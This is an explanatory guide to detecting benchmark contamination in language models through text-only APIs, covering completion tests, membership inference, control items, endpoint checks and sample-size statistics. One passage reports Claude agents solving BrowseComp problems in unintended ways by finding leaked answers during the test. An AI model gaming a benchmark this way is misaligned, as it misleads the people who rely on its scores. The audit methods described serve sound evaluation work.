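# Detecting benchmark contamination in a language model through a text-only API

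## What contamination is, and what can be tested from text alone

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with official answers, which researchers, companies and governments use to score and compare language models. Each question or task, together with its official answer, is called an item. Benchmark contamination occurs when a model learns items in training, which makes its score an unfair measure of its ability. Many people who want to check for contamination work outside the company that built the model. An ordinary API account lets their programs send text to the model and get text back, but doesn't give them access to the training data or the model's internals.

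SWE-bench Verified, a typical case, is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task starts from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and a model succeeds if its code change passes hidden tests. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% over the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then looked for contamination. For every task, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question another model over 15 turns and try to draw out details of the task. Two of the three models examined belonged to competitors (Claude Opus 4.5 to Anthropic, Gemini 3 Flash to Google), and OpenAI tested these much as any paying customer could, by sending prompts and reading replies. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's original bug fix, down to the line numbers, from little more than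 the task's identifier.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later reported that leading models' scores on the public part of that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models or training on the tasks could produce such a rise. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through every question and the other by using the answer key. An examiner needs evidence other than their marks to tell them apart.

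### How items reach the training data

Developers train a language model in stages. They pretrain it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of chosen examples and use reinforcement learning to reward good answers to practice problems. Benchmark items can enter the training data at any of these stages, most simply as direct copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data that Olmo 3's developers publish. The reinforcement learning set contained verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the developers had reported scores. The developers have since corrected the error.

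*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists solution fragments, discussion records and synthetic data among the material that can still point a model towards the right answer after exact copies are removed. The SWE-bench tasks come from projects that publish release notes, which can do the same. The hidden tests for one task required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter anyway, along with the approximate version of the software that introduced it.

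Reworded copies are harder to filter than verbatim ones. Spiesberger and colleagues counted a training example as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example was enough to solve the item. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, using a language model to judge matches. They found semantic duplicates for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for about 76% of their test problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Standard filters, such as a search for shared runs of 13 tokens, each removed at most 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. Tasks as elementary as flattening a nested list are bound to recur in any large body of code, which makes the MBPP figure less alarming but is a weaker explanation for the CodeForces figure.

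*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) adds that contamination can also occur after release, through a model's interactions with users. An auditor who pastes private test items into a chat service may therefore be leaking them. A model with web search or file access can also find the answers during the test itself, which Angulo and colleagues class as "acquired" contamination. This does not involve training data, so an auditor who wants to study training should switch such tools off.

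### Exposure and score inflation

Researchers use "contamination" to mean either exposure or score inflation. Exposure is the presence of benchmark items, verbatim or reworded, in a model's training data. Score inflation is the part of a benchmark score that does not carry over to new, equally hard items. Some methods address only score inflation. ConStat, for example, defines contamination as performance that fails to generalize. *Excess Separability* (2026) traces a related distinction to Magar and Schwartz, who separated memorizing an item from exploiting it, where the memorized item changes the model's answer.

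A model can be trained on benchmark questions and still score no measurably higher on them. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained small models from scratch, planted benchmark questions in the training text a set number of times, and kept 10,000 other questions out for comparison. One model had 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. After training on about 40 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or a piece of one), it scored 18 percentage points higher on questions that had appeared 12 times than on the held-out ones. By about 300 tokens per parameter, the model had forgotten the questions as it trained on new text, and the gap had shrunk to within the margin of error.

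Exposure can still raise scores. A 774-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter gained 15 points from four repetitions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the forgetting, but found that questions repeated 144 times still gave a statistically significant gain after a long stretch of further training. Many recent models train on far more than the once-recommended 20 tokens per parameter, which favours forgetting. Models see the items in a fine-tuning set late in training, so they have less time to forget them.

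In *LogProber*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) found that a model's familiarity with test questions can change without its accuracy changing, and vice versa. They fine-tuned a model on the questions of a short reasoning test without the answers. A measure based on token probabilities showed that the questions had become highly familiar to the model, but its accuracy did not improve. When they trained it only to produce the answers, its accuracy rose, but the measure did not detect the training.

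The clearest example of inflation without exposure again comes from Spiesberger and colleagues, who fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in story form. Accuracy on the held-out half rose from 66% to 87%. Fine-tuning on reworded versions of the first half had about the same effect. Accuracy on a related detective-story benchmark stayed flat, so the model had apparently learned patterns specific to MuSR rather than a broader skill. This evidence is weak, because the model scored barely above chance on the detective stories before and after fine-tuning. The experiment also complicates the definition of score inflation. Accuracy would rise on new items in exactly MuSR's format too, which would make the score look sound. Only new items that test the same ability in another form would reveal the problem.

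### Token probabilities and levels of access

At each position in a text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so programmers work with logarithms, which they can add. Some APIs return these logarithms as "logprobs".

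The software that runs the model then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. With greedy output, it picks the most likely token at each step. Otherwise it picks at random according to the tokens' probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06. A temperature of zero means greedy output. Some APIs also offer prefill, which lets the user write the start of the model's reply.

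Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce or recognize specific training text. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. It works badly on single texts. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that such methods perform near chance on real pretraining data, most of which a model processes only about once. Adding up weak signals over a whole dataset works better, which suits an auditor who is testing a benchmark rather than a single item.

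How much of this machinery an auditor can observe depends on the level of access:

- **Text only.** The auditor sends text and receives text.
- **Text with probabilities.** The API also returns logprobs, ideally for text that the auditor supplies as well as for the model's reply.
- **Full weights.** The auditor holds a copy of the model, can compute any probability and can inspect the internal activity behind it.

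Cheng and colleagues call these levels black-box, gray-box and white-box, and also count access to the training data as white-box. Lau and colleagues also reserve "black-box" for text alone. Others use the term more broadly. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, present a method that uses only log-probability queries. Yax and colleagues describe their setting as black-box but read the probability of every token in a question. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) also classifies the test by Oren and colleagues as a black-box probe. Because usage varies, a reader has to check a method's description for the words "log-likelihood", "loss" or "perplexity" to know whether it will run on a text-only API.

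### What an auditor loses without probabilities

Lau and colleagues report that major providers increasingly restrict or disable logprobs. This puts several of the best-known contamination tests out of reach.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the negative average log-probability of the text's tokens. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Training on a text lowers its perplexity, so *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) describes a simple detector that classifies an item as contaminated when its perplexity falls below a threshold. This detector can wrongly flag plain or formulaic text, which has low perplexity whether or not the model trained on it.

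Min-K% Prob, a method by Shi and colleagues, averages the log probabilities of the least likely K per cent (say 20) of an item's tokens. A text that is new to the model usually contains a few words to which the model assigns low probability, such as an odd name or an unexpected number. If even the least likely words have fairly high probabilities, the model may have been trained on the text.

A text-only API rules out Min-K% and perplexity, but both are less accurate than their fame suggests. Lau and colleagues compared detectors on 11 open models with known training data. They used the AUC, the probability that a test scores a random exposed case above a random unexposed one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Min-K% scored 0.599, and plain loss, the logarithm of perplexity, scored 0.585. CoDeC, which also needs probabilities, scored 0.961, so it is possible to make better use of them.

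The ordering test of Oren and colleagues is a more serious loss, because it controls the false positive rate, the share of unexposed datasets that a test wrongly flags. It relies on the order in which a benchmark's public file lists its items. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file has no reason to find it likelier than any other. The auditor cuts the file into blocks of consecutive items. For each block, the auditor computes

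s = log p(items in published order) − average of log p(items in shuffled order)

and then applies a standard statistical test, the t-test, to see whether the average of s over all blocks is above zero. With a threshold of 5%, about one unexposed benchmark in 20 will set off a false alarm.

To evaluate the test, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text into which they had inserted test sets of roughly 500 to 1,500 items. The test flagged every set that appeared ten or more times, with very high statistical confidence. It began to work at around four copies and could not reliably detect a set that appeared only once. The test assumes that the items are in arbitrary order, which is not true of numbered or sorted items. It is also built to detect verbatim copies of a file, so a clean result does not rule out training on reworded items.

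All three methods need the probability that the model assigns to text chosen by the auditor, but a text-only API returns only the text that the model generates. Repeated sampling can recover a little of this information. If a model gives the same next word in 80 of 100 attempts at temperature 1, the probability of that word is around 0.8. But measuring a probability of one in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of attempts at a single position, and Min-K% depends on such unlikely words. The ordering test would need such estimates for every token in a benchmark, many times over.

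### The tests that remain

Five kinds of test need only text, and all of them infer contamination from behaviour that could have another cause, such as high ability or an easily guessed phrase. An auditor therefore also runs them on control items, comparable items that the model cannot have seen, to measure how often the tests give false positives. Control items usually come from material produced after the training cut-off, the date when the developer says the training data ends. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, advise reporting "no contamination detected" as a result limited to the method and level of access used, not as evidence of a clean training set.

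| Test | What the auditor does | Signal | Meaning of contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Gives the model part of an item, or just its identifier, and asks for the rest | Wording too close to the original to be a guess | Exposure |
| Quizzes on wording | Asks the model to pick the original text from reworded versions, or to fill in a hidden part | Correct choices more often than on control items | Exposure |
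| Repeated or single-token sampling | Requests many answers to one item, or one next token at many points in its text | Answers that barely vary, or next tokens that match the original in a pattern typical of training text | Exposure |
| Score comparison | Scores the model on the benchmark and on reworded, new or later items of equal difficulty | A drop in accuracy away from the original items | Score inflation |
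| Answers that only exposure explains | Looks for official answers that are wrong, or for marker strings planted in the benchmark's files, in the model's replies | A match that neither skill nor luck would plausibly produce | Exposure, and also score inflation where the match earns a point |

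## Setting up the audit: the question, the control items and the interface

Before sending the first query, an auditor has to decide what claim to test, which control items to use, how to configure the model and how many items to send. It helps to write these choices down in advance, because an auditor who tries many settings and reports only the one with the most matches can make a clean model look contaminated.

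### Choosing the claim

An audit can test a claim about one item, a whole dataset or a score. To test whether contamination inflated a score, the auditor compares the model's accuracy on the benchmark with its accuracy on other items. Evidence that the model was exposed to the benchmark is not enough to show inflation, because a model can train on questions without measurably improving its score.

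Claims about single items are the hardest to support. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested how well five membership inference methods could distinguish training texts from texts in the matching test set. They used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. Outside GitHub code, no method reached an AUC of 0.6 on any model, partly because the unseen texts shared much of their wording with the training data. On average, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia texts also appeared in the training data.

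Better methods help only a little. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks, which requires training many reference models for comparison. Its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, and few outside auditors could afford to run it on a large model.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that membership inference works on language models only when the auditor tests many documents together. Lau and colleagues' text-only test likewise detected 89% of exposed datasets but only 17% of exposed documents, with the threshold set to flag 5% of unexposed cases. An auditor should therefore make claims about the dataset by default, and claim that a model was exposed to a particular item only on much stronger evidence, such as a long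 passage reproduced word for word.

The claim should also specify whether reworded copies count as exposure. Duan and colleagues replaced a single random token in texts from the training set, and the detectors classified nearly all of them as unseen.

### Choosing control items

Suppose a model completes 12 of 100 benchmark items word for word. It may have trained on them, or the items may be so formulaic that any good model could finish them. Without controls, the auditor can't tell which explanation is right or estimate the test's false positive rate.

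Lau and colleagues audited commercial models on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores suggest exposure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.57 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.34 on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. On the controls, it scored 0.50 for problems from a 2026 mathematics contest and 0.48 for Reddit posts from 2026. The 95% interval for GPQA overlaps those of both controls, so the gap between GPQA and MMLU does not by itself show that the model had seen GPQA. Auditors have to run the controls on each model separately because the scores vary between models. Kimi-k2.6 scored only 0.30 on the same contest problems.

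Controls usually come from material written after the training cut-off, which may also differ from the benchmark in topic and style. Duan and colleagues measured this effect by changing only the controls and keeping the model and training texts the same. With Wikipedia articles from the same period as the training data, the best method had an AUC of 0.579 on the largest model. With articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the training articles, its AUC rose to 0.796. The increase came from differences between newer and older articles, so it is not evidence that the method was better at detecting training data.

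Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested this objection by building "blind" classifiers that use only the texts and never query a model. On eight published membership inference datasets, the blind classifiers outperformed the best reported attacks. One of these datasets, WikiMIA, contrasts Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 with pages from 2023 onwards. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best attack identified 43.2% of the training texts. Checking whether the latest date in each text fell before 2023 identified 52.3%, and a classifier based on word counts identified 94.7%.

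Narrowing the time gap reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Das and colleagues found that scientific papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a tag used in submissions to a particular conference. Matching the age of the content can fail too. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) examined two sets of old books with similar original publication dates, one added to the Project Gutenberg website before a model's release and one after. A word-count classifier separated them with an AUC of 0.997, largely because the site's standard introductory text had changed. Cutting the first and last tenth of each book lowered the AUC only to 0.889. The same classifier performed close to chance on texts that the developers of a training set had split at random.

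An auditor can run this check before spending anything on queries:

1. Combine the benchmark items and the controls, and label each item by its group.
2. Train a simple word-count classifier on 80% of them.
3. Measure its AUC on the remaining 20%, and repeat with different splits if the sets are small.
4. If the AUC is well above 0.5, read the most predictive words and revise the controls.

An AUC near 0.5 suggests that the groups match but doesn't prove it, because a more capable classifier might find subtler differences. Revising the controls can also introduce new differences. When Duan and colleagues removed unseen texts that overlapped heavily with the training data, the remaining texts were unusual. Meeus and colleagues found that on medical papers this filtering raised the word-count classifier's AUC from about 0.5 to 0.78.

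A failed check shows that a contamination test could be responding to something other than contamination, though the test may still be useful. Lau and colleagues investigated this with GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (programming exercises), which a text classifier separates perfectly. Their test could not tell the two sets apart when a small model had been fine-tuned on both or neither, but it separated them with an AUC of about 0.95 when the model had been fine-tuned on only one. In a larger experiment, they randomly assigned 16 collections of text to "seen" and "unseen" groups. Their test's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.952 on the original date-based comparison. The AUC of a rival method based on text compression fell from 0.759 to 0.550, so much of its apparent success may have come from differences between the texts. An auditor can run a similar trial on a small open model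 before using a test on a commercial one.

The best controls are items that the benchmark's creators set aside at random before publishing the rest. They come from the same writers, sources and period, and they remain valid as long as nobody leaks them. Few benchmarks have such a set. The next best option is to write new items by the original procedure and match them to the benchmark in subject, format, length and difficulty. Genre matters as much as date. Of the nine false alarms that Lau and colleagues' test produced on base models, six came from a single collection of 2025 patents.

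The auditor also needs reason to believe that the model hasn't seen the controls. Published cut-off dates are an imperfect guide, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some material from after the official date. If the model has seen some of the controls, they will test positive more often, and the audit will tend to underestimate exposure.

### Can such a test prove training?

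Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better controls cannot solve the problem completely. They consider someone who wants to convince a judge that a company trained a model on a particular text. That person has to show that the model's behaviour would be unlikely if the company had left the text out. The relevant false positive rate is

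FPR = probability that the test flags the text, over repeated training runs without it

Nobody outside the company can sample from those training runs, because the training data is secret and retraining a large model even once would cost too much. Control items instead measure how often the test flags other texts on the one model that exists. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a text that would set off the test in half of all training runs that left it out, and controls that never would. The false positive rate estimated from the controls would be zero, but the true rate for that text is 50%.

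One proposed remedy is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts of it. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random from options that included Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles. Drafts also tend to be less polished than the final version, which is another reason the model might assign the published text a higher probability.

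Their own solution is to build randomness in before publication. Suppose a benchmark's creators write N equally good versions of an item, publish one chosen at random and keep the others secret. If the published version had no influence on the model, it is equally likely to take any place when the model ranks all N. Therefore

probability that the published version ranks in the top k ≤ k / N

With 100 versions, an unexposed model ranks the published one first at most 1% of the time. This holds whatever preferences the model has, because the published version was chosen at random, independently of them. Ranking all the versions requires token probabilities, but a text-only auditor can ask the model to pick one version, and the same reasoning applies. The ordering test of Oren and colleagues is similar, but its alternatives are shuffled orders of the benchmark.

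Random versions still face the Harry Potter problem if people discuss the published one online. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer random strings, which benchmark creators can plant in their files. These strings carry no useful information, and only a web crawler is likely to read them. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, which are statistical patterns hidden in the wording, and long, unpredictable passages extracted from the model. They argue that a model is very unlikely to produce such a passage by chance.

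Most public benchmarks have neither secret random versions nor markers, so the objection still applies to them. But it concerns proof, and an audit can be useful without proof. How much the objection matters also depends on the claim. A model may have learned a test question from a forum post without ever training on the benchmark's own file. Someone would need to rule this out before alleging that a company used the file, but not to decide whether to trust the score, because the model has been exposed to the question either way.

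### Fixing the interface

The same model can behave differently depending on how the auditor reaches it, so the auditor should keep the following settings fixed and record them:

- **Model version.** Use a dated version name where the provider offers one, because a general name may later point to a newer model.
- **System prompt.** This is a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Chat products usually add a hidden one, which could, for example, discourage the model from quoting texts. An API normally lets the auditor leave it empty or supply the same one each time.
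- **Reasoning mode.** Tests of recall work best with extended reasoning switched off, since a model that reasons at length may work out an answer it has never seen. For a test of score inflation, the auditor should use the mode behind the published score.
- **Temperature.** Zero suits most tests, except those that look at variation between answers. In Lau and colleagues' experiments, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the AUC only from 0.811 to 0.771, so a provider that forbids zero does not make an audit impossible.
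- **Tools.** Switch off web search, file access and code execution.

BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find online, so web search has to stay on, but some of its answers have leaked onto the web. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that an improved detection system flagged 11 problems that a team of Claude agents had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still solved eight, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also found 11 such cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only five answers remained correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. The reruns show that a model that has found a leaked answer may still be able to solve the problem without it.

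Angulo and colleagues point out that this "acquired" contamination occurs during a particular run, so a benchmark's creators can't certify in advance that their benchmark is free of it. Even a new item is vulnerable once its answer is online. The answer may also be in the test environment, for instance when a software project's version history already contains the bug fix. They recommend isolating the model and reading the record of its actions. They don't accept telling the model not to look for answers as a safeguard, because that relies on the model's cooperation.

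Some services may search the web without making it obvious. A simple check is to ask about several events from the past few days. Correct, specific answers suggest the model has a source of information other than its training.

### Token probabilities and prefill

Support for token probabilities varies by provider, and any list dates quickly because providers are increasingly restricting them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the main APIs in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned logprobs for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, Google's Vertex AI for up to five, and Cohere for one. Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. These logprobs were for the model's own output, so they are not enough to compute perplexity or Min-K% on a benchmark item.

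Prefill is also becoming less common. Lau and colleagues used it in 2026 with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-k2.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but they report that some providers have withdrawn it for newer models. This matters for tests in which a model has to continue a text. In one comparison, the model's most likely next token matched the original document at about 73% of positions when the text appeared as the start of the model's own reply. When the same text appeared in a user's message, it matched at fewer than 2%, because the model responded to the text instead of continuing it.

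An API can accept a prefill even if the model does not continue it properly. Without added context, about 93% of the two Claude models' replies were in an assistant's voice, and Lau and colleagues did not treat the resulting scores as evidence of contamination. Opus 4.5 had received the maximum score of 1.00 on a set of mathematics problems, based on three changed predictions in a single document.

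Support for logprobs and prefilled replies can differ between two models from the same company, so the auditor should test the exact endpoint on the day of the audit. One request can ask for logprobs, and another can prefill a reply with the start of a counting sequence or a famous speech to see whether the model continues it. If either fails, the auditor should choose tests that work through ordinary messages and run the controls the same way.

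### Checking that the endpoint serves the right model

Many companies host models that others developed, and a host could save money by serving a smaller model under the same name. Asking the model what it is does not reliably detect this. Cai and colleagues found that models could generally identify their family and developer but not their exact size. The check was also much less accurate when a system prompt told three other models that they were Meta's LLaMA.

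Comparing writing style works better. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, classifiers trained on model outputs distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same family with about 80%. They performed at chance when Cai and colleagues tested them on detecting quantized copies, which store the model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. This weakness is tolerable in a contamination audit because a quantized copy has the same training history as the original.

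An auditor who can run a trusted copy of the model can use a statistical test to compare the copy's replies with the endpoint's. The auditor sends both the same prompts and counts how often two replies have the same token in the same position. If replies from the same source agree more often than replies from different sources, the models probably differ. To judge whether the difference could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates the difference each time. Cai and colleagues found that this test rarely detected quantization in smaller models. It also failed when a host substituted another version for only 20% of requests.

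A dishonest host could recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. The audit would then describe the advertised model correctly, but ordinary customers would be using a different one.

Endpoints can also change during an audit. Chauvin and colleagues describe a text-only method for detecting this in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*. The auditor tries thousands of very short prompts and keeps those for which the first token of the reply varies across attempts. For these prompts, two candidate tokens are almost tied, so even a small change to the model is likely to shift the balance. Repeating the prompts later and comparing the replies will reveal the change. They monitored commercial APIs this way and found several undisclosed changes. In another case, which it had announced publicly, Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral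 model to a different 14-billion-parameter one.

An auditor can use such prompts at the beginning and end of a contamination audit, and should also mix benchmark and control items in random order. If the auditor sends all the benchmark items on Monday and all the controls on Thursday, a change on Wednesday could look like contamination.

### Choosing the sample size

Suppose an auditor draws 100 items at random from a large benchmark and finds no matches. The true match rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no matches in 100 independent items is (1 − p)^100. Setting this equal to 5% gives

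p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the match rate is below about 3%. When no items match, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of items. The exact bound is about 11% for 25 items, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 items.

This limit applies only to matches, and exposure may be much more common. If the test produces a match for only one in ten exposed items, a match rate of 3% would correspond to 30% of items being exposed. Trials on models with known training data give a rough idea of this detection rate, though the rate may differ for the model under audit.

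When there are matches, the auditor compares them with the controls. Suppose the test finds 12 matches in 100 benchmark items and 2 in 100 controls. Fisher's exact test starts from the 14 matches in total and asks how often chance alone would place at least 12 of them in the benchmark group. The number of ways to choose which items match gives

p = [C(100,12) × C(100,2) + C(100,13) × C(100,1) + C(100,14)] / C(200,14) ≈ 0.005

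where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the two groups were equally likely to produce matches, a result this lopsided in the benchmark's direction would occur about once in 200 audits. The same calculation for 3 matches in 25 benchmark items and 1 in 25 controls gives a p-value of about 0.30, even though the match rates, 12% and 4%, are not very different from those in the larger sample.

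The p-value accounts only for chance. If the benchmark items are more formulaic than the controls, a larger sample will make the wrong conclusion look more certain. The calculation also assumes the items are independent, so ten questions about the same passage should not count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who checks ten clean models at a 5% threshold has about a 40% chance of at least one, if the tests are independent. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.5%, brings that chance back below 5%. The stricter threshold requires larger samples, but these are often affordable. Lau and colleagues spent at most $133 to audit five commercial models on 12 datasets, most of them with 100 documents each.

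## Asking the model to complete or recall benchmark items

The most direct test for exposure is to show a model part of a benchmark item and ask for the rest. If the model returns a long, unusual passage word for word, it has almost certainly trained on that passage or a close copy. Most results are harder to interpret because a capable model can guess short or formulaic text it has never seen, and models can reproduce only a small part of their training data.

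### Guided instruction

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, designed a completion test that needs only ten items and an ordinary API account. It examines one split of a dataset at a time, such as the training set or the test set. The central idea, which they call guided instruction, is to tell the model where the item comes from:

1. Draw ten items at random from the split.
2. Cut each item at a random point. If the item is a pair of sentences, keep the first and hide the second.
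3. Send a guided prompt. It names the dataset and split, gives the visible text and the item's official label, and asks for the rest exactly as it appears in the dataset.
4. Send a general prompt with the same text and label. It asks for a suitable continuation but names no dataset.
5. Compare both replies with the hidden text.

They ran every prompt at temperature zero. One of their examples comes from WNLI, a dataset about what pronouns refer to. In the first part of the item, a dog chases a cat up a tree, and then "It waited at the top." The second part, "The cat waited at the top," is labeled as following from the first. Given the guided prompt, GPT-4 reproduced the second part word for word. Given the general prompt, it wrote a longer sentence saying that the cat was at the top of the tree and that the dog had chased it there.

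A better result with the guided prompt does not prove contamination, although Golchin and Surdeanu argue that nothing else can explain it because the prompt adds only the dataset's name. WNLI's creators wrote the second sentence of each pair by replacing a pronoun with a noun. In the WNLI example, a model that had only read a description of the dataset could do the same with an item it had never seen and produce the same six words. The guided prompt also requires an exact match, which the general prompt does not. An auditor can check for both effects by writing new items in the dataset's format and sending them with the same guided prompt, including the dataset's name.

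The test offers two ways to turn ten replies into a verdict. The overlap rule compares average similarity scores under the two prompts. One of the scores is ROUGE-L, which in its common form is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

where m and n are the lengths of the two texts in words, and L is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. GPT-4's general reply to the WNLI item has 15 words, the original has 6, and they share 5 in order, so the score is 10/21, or about 0.48. An exact copy scores 1. The other score, BLEURT, uses a trained model to judge similarity of meaning. The auditor then applies a bootstrap test to the ten differences between guided and general scores. In a typical version, a program draws ten of the differences at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times. If nearly all the averages are above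 zero, the advantage of the guided prompt is unlikely to be luck, and the rule labels the split contaminated.

The match rule labels a split contaminated if the guided replies include at least one exact match or at least two near-exact matches. It does not use the general prompt. GPT-4 decides what counts as a match, using a few human-graded examples.

Golchin and Surdeanu tried both rules on two splits of each of seven datasets, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for a total of 28 settings. The match rule agreed with two human experts on all 14 splits for GPT-4 and on 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5, which gives the paper's reported accuracy of 92–100%. The overlap rule was less reliable. With ROUGE-L, it agreed with the experts on 13 splits for GPT-4 but only 7 for GPT-3.5, where it flagged six splits they considered clean and missed the only one they considered contaminated.

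The 92–100% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The experts applied the same rule, one exact or two near-exact matches, to the same model's completions. Their agreement with GPT-4 shows that it can recognize matching texts about as well as people can, but not that the datasets were in the training data, which the experts could not inspect. On GPT-3.5, the match rule flagged nothing, and a rule that labeled every dataset clean without sending a query would also have agreed with the experts on 13 of 14 splits.

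Golchin and Surdeanu got better evidence from a smaller experiment in which they knew the model had been trained on the data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on parts of three training splits that it had previously failed to reproduce. Afterwards, the match rule found at least one exact match in each. For an item about Jupiter, the original model had reworded the first sentence, but the fine-tuned model returned the correct second sentence, "Jupiter has twelve moons." They also obtained near-exact copies of GSM8K training questions from GPT-4, whose developer had disclosed that some of that split was in the training data. The fine-tuning experiment was an easy test, however, because the training text gave the dataset's name and split with each item, as the guided prompt does, and the model had been trained on the items very recently. The name may help less with an item that was in the model's training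 data years earlier, on a web page that did not mention the dataset.

Ten items are enough for a quick screen but not for a firm conclusion. If a model has a 1% chance of completing an unseen item exactly, the match rule will flag a clean split about 10% of the time on exact matches alone, since 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.10. If the chance is 5%, which is plausible for sentences as short as WNLI's, the false positive rate is about 40%. Finding no exact match in ten items is also consistent with a true match rate of up to 26%, by the calculation in the previous section.

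These results all come from the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they are weak evidence of how well guided instruction works on current models. "Data Contamination Quiz", a later paper by the same researchers, reports higher detection rates with a method that asks the model to pick out the original wording.

### Completing part of a problem

In 2025, several research groups found that reinforcement learning improved the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, even when the rewards were random or wrong. The same training produced little improvement in Meta's Llama 3.1. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's training data had already included the test problems, and that almost any further training could lead it to produce the memorized answers.

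In this test, the models received the first 80%, 60% or 40% of each problem and continued it using greedy decoding. MATH-500, the benchmark under suspicion, contains 500 competition problems that had been public for years. The comparison benchmarks were the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, and a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, both of which appeared after the models were released. The table gives the share of problems for which a model reproduced the rest exactly.

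| Model | Problems | 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 (500) | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 (30) | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench (100) | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 (500) | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2025 (30) | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench (100) | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

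In one case, the prompt was only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama completed the prompt with a different question and answered that.

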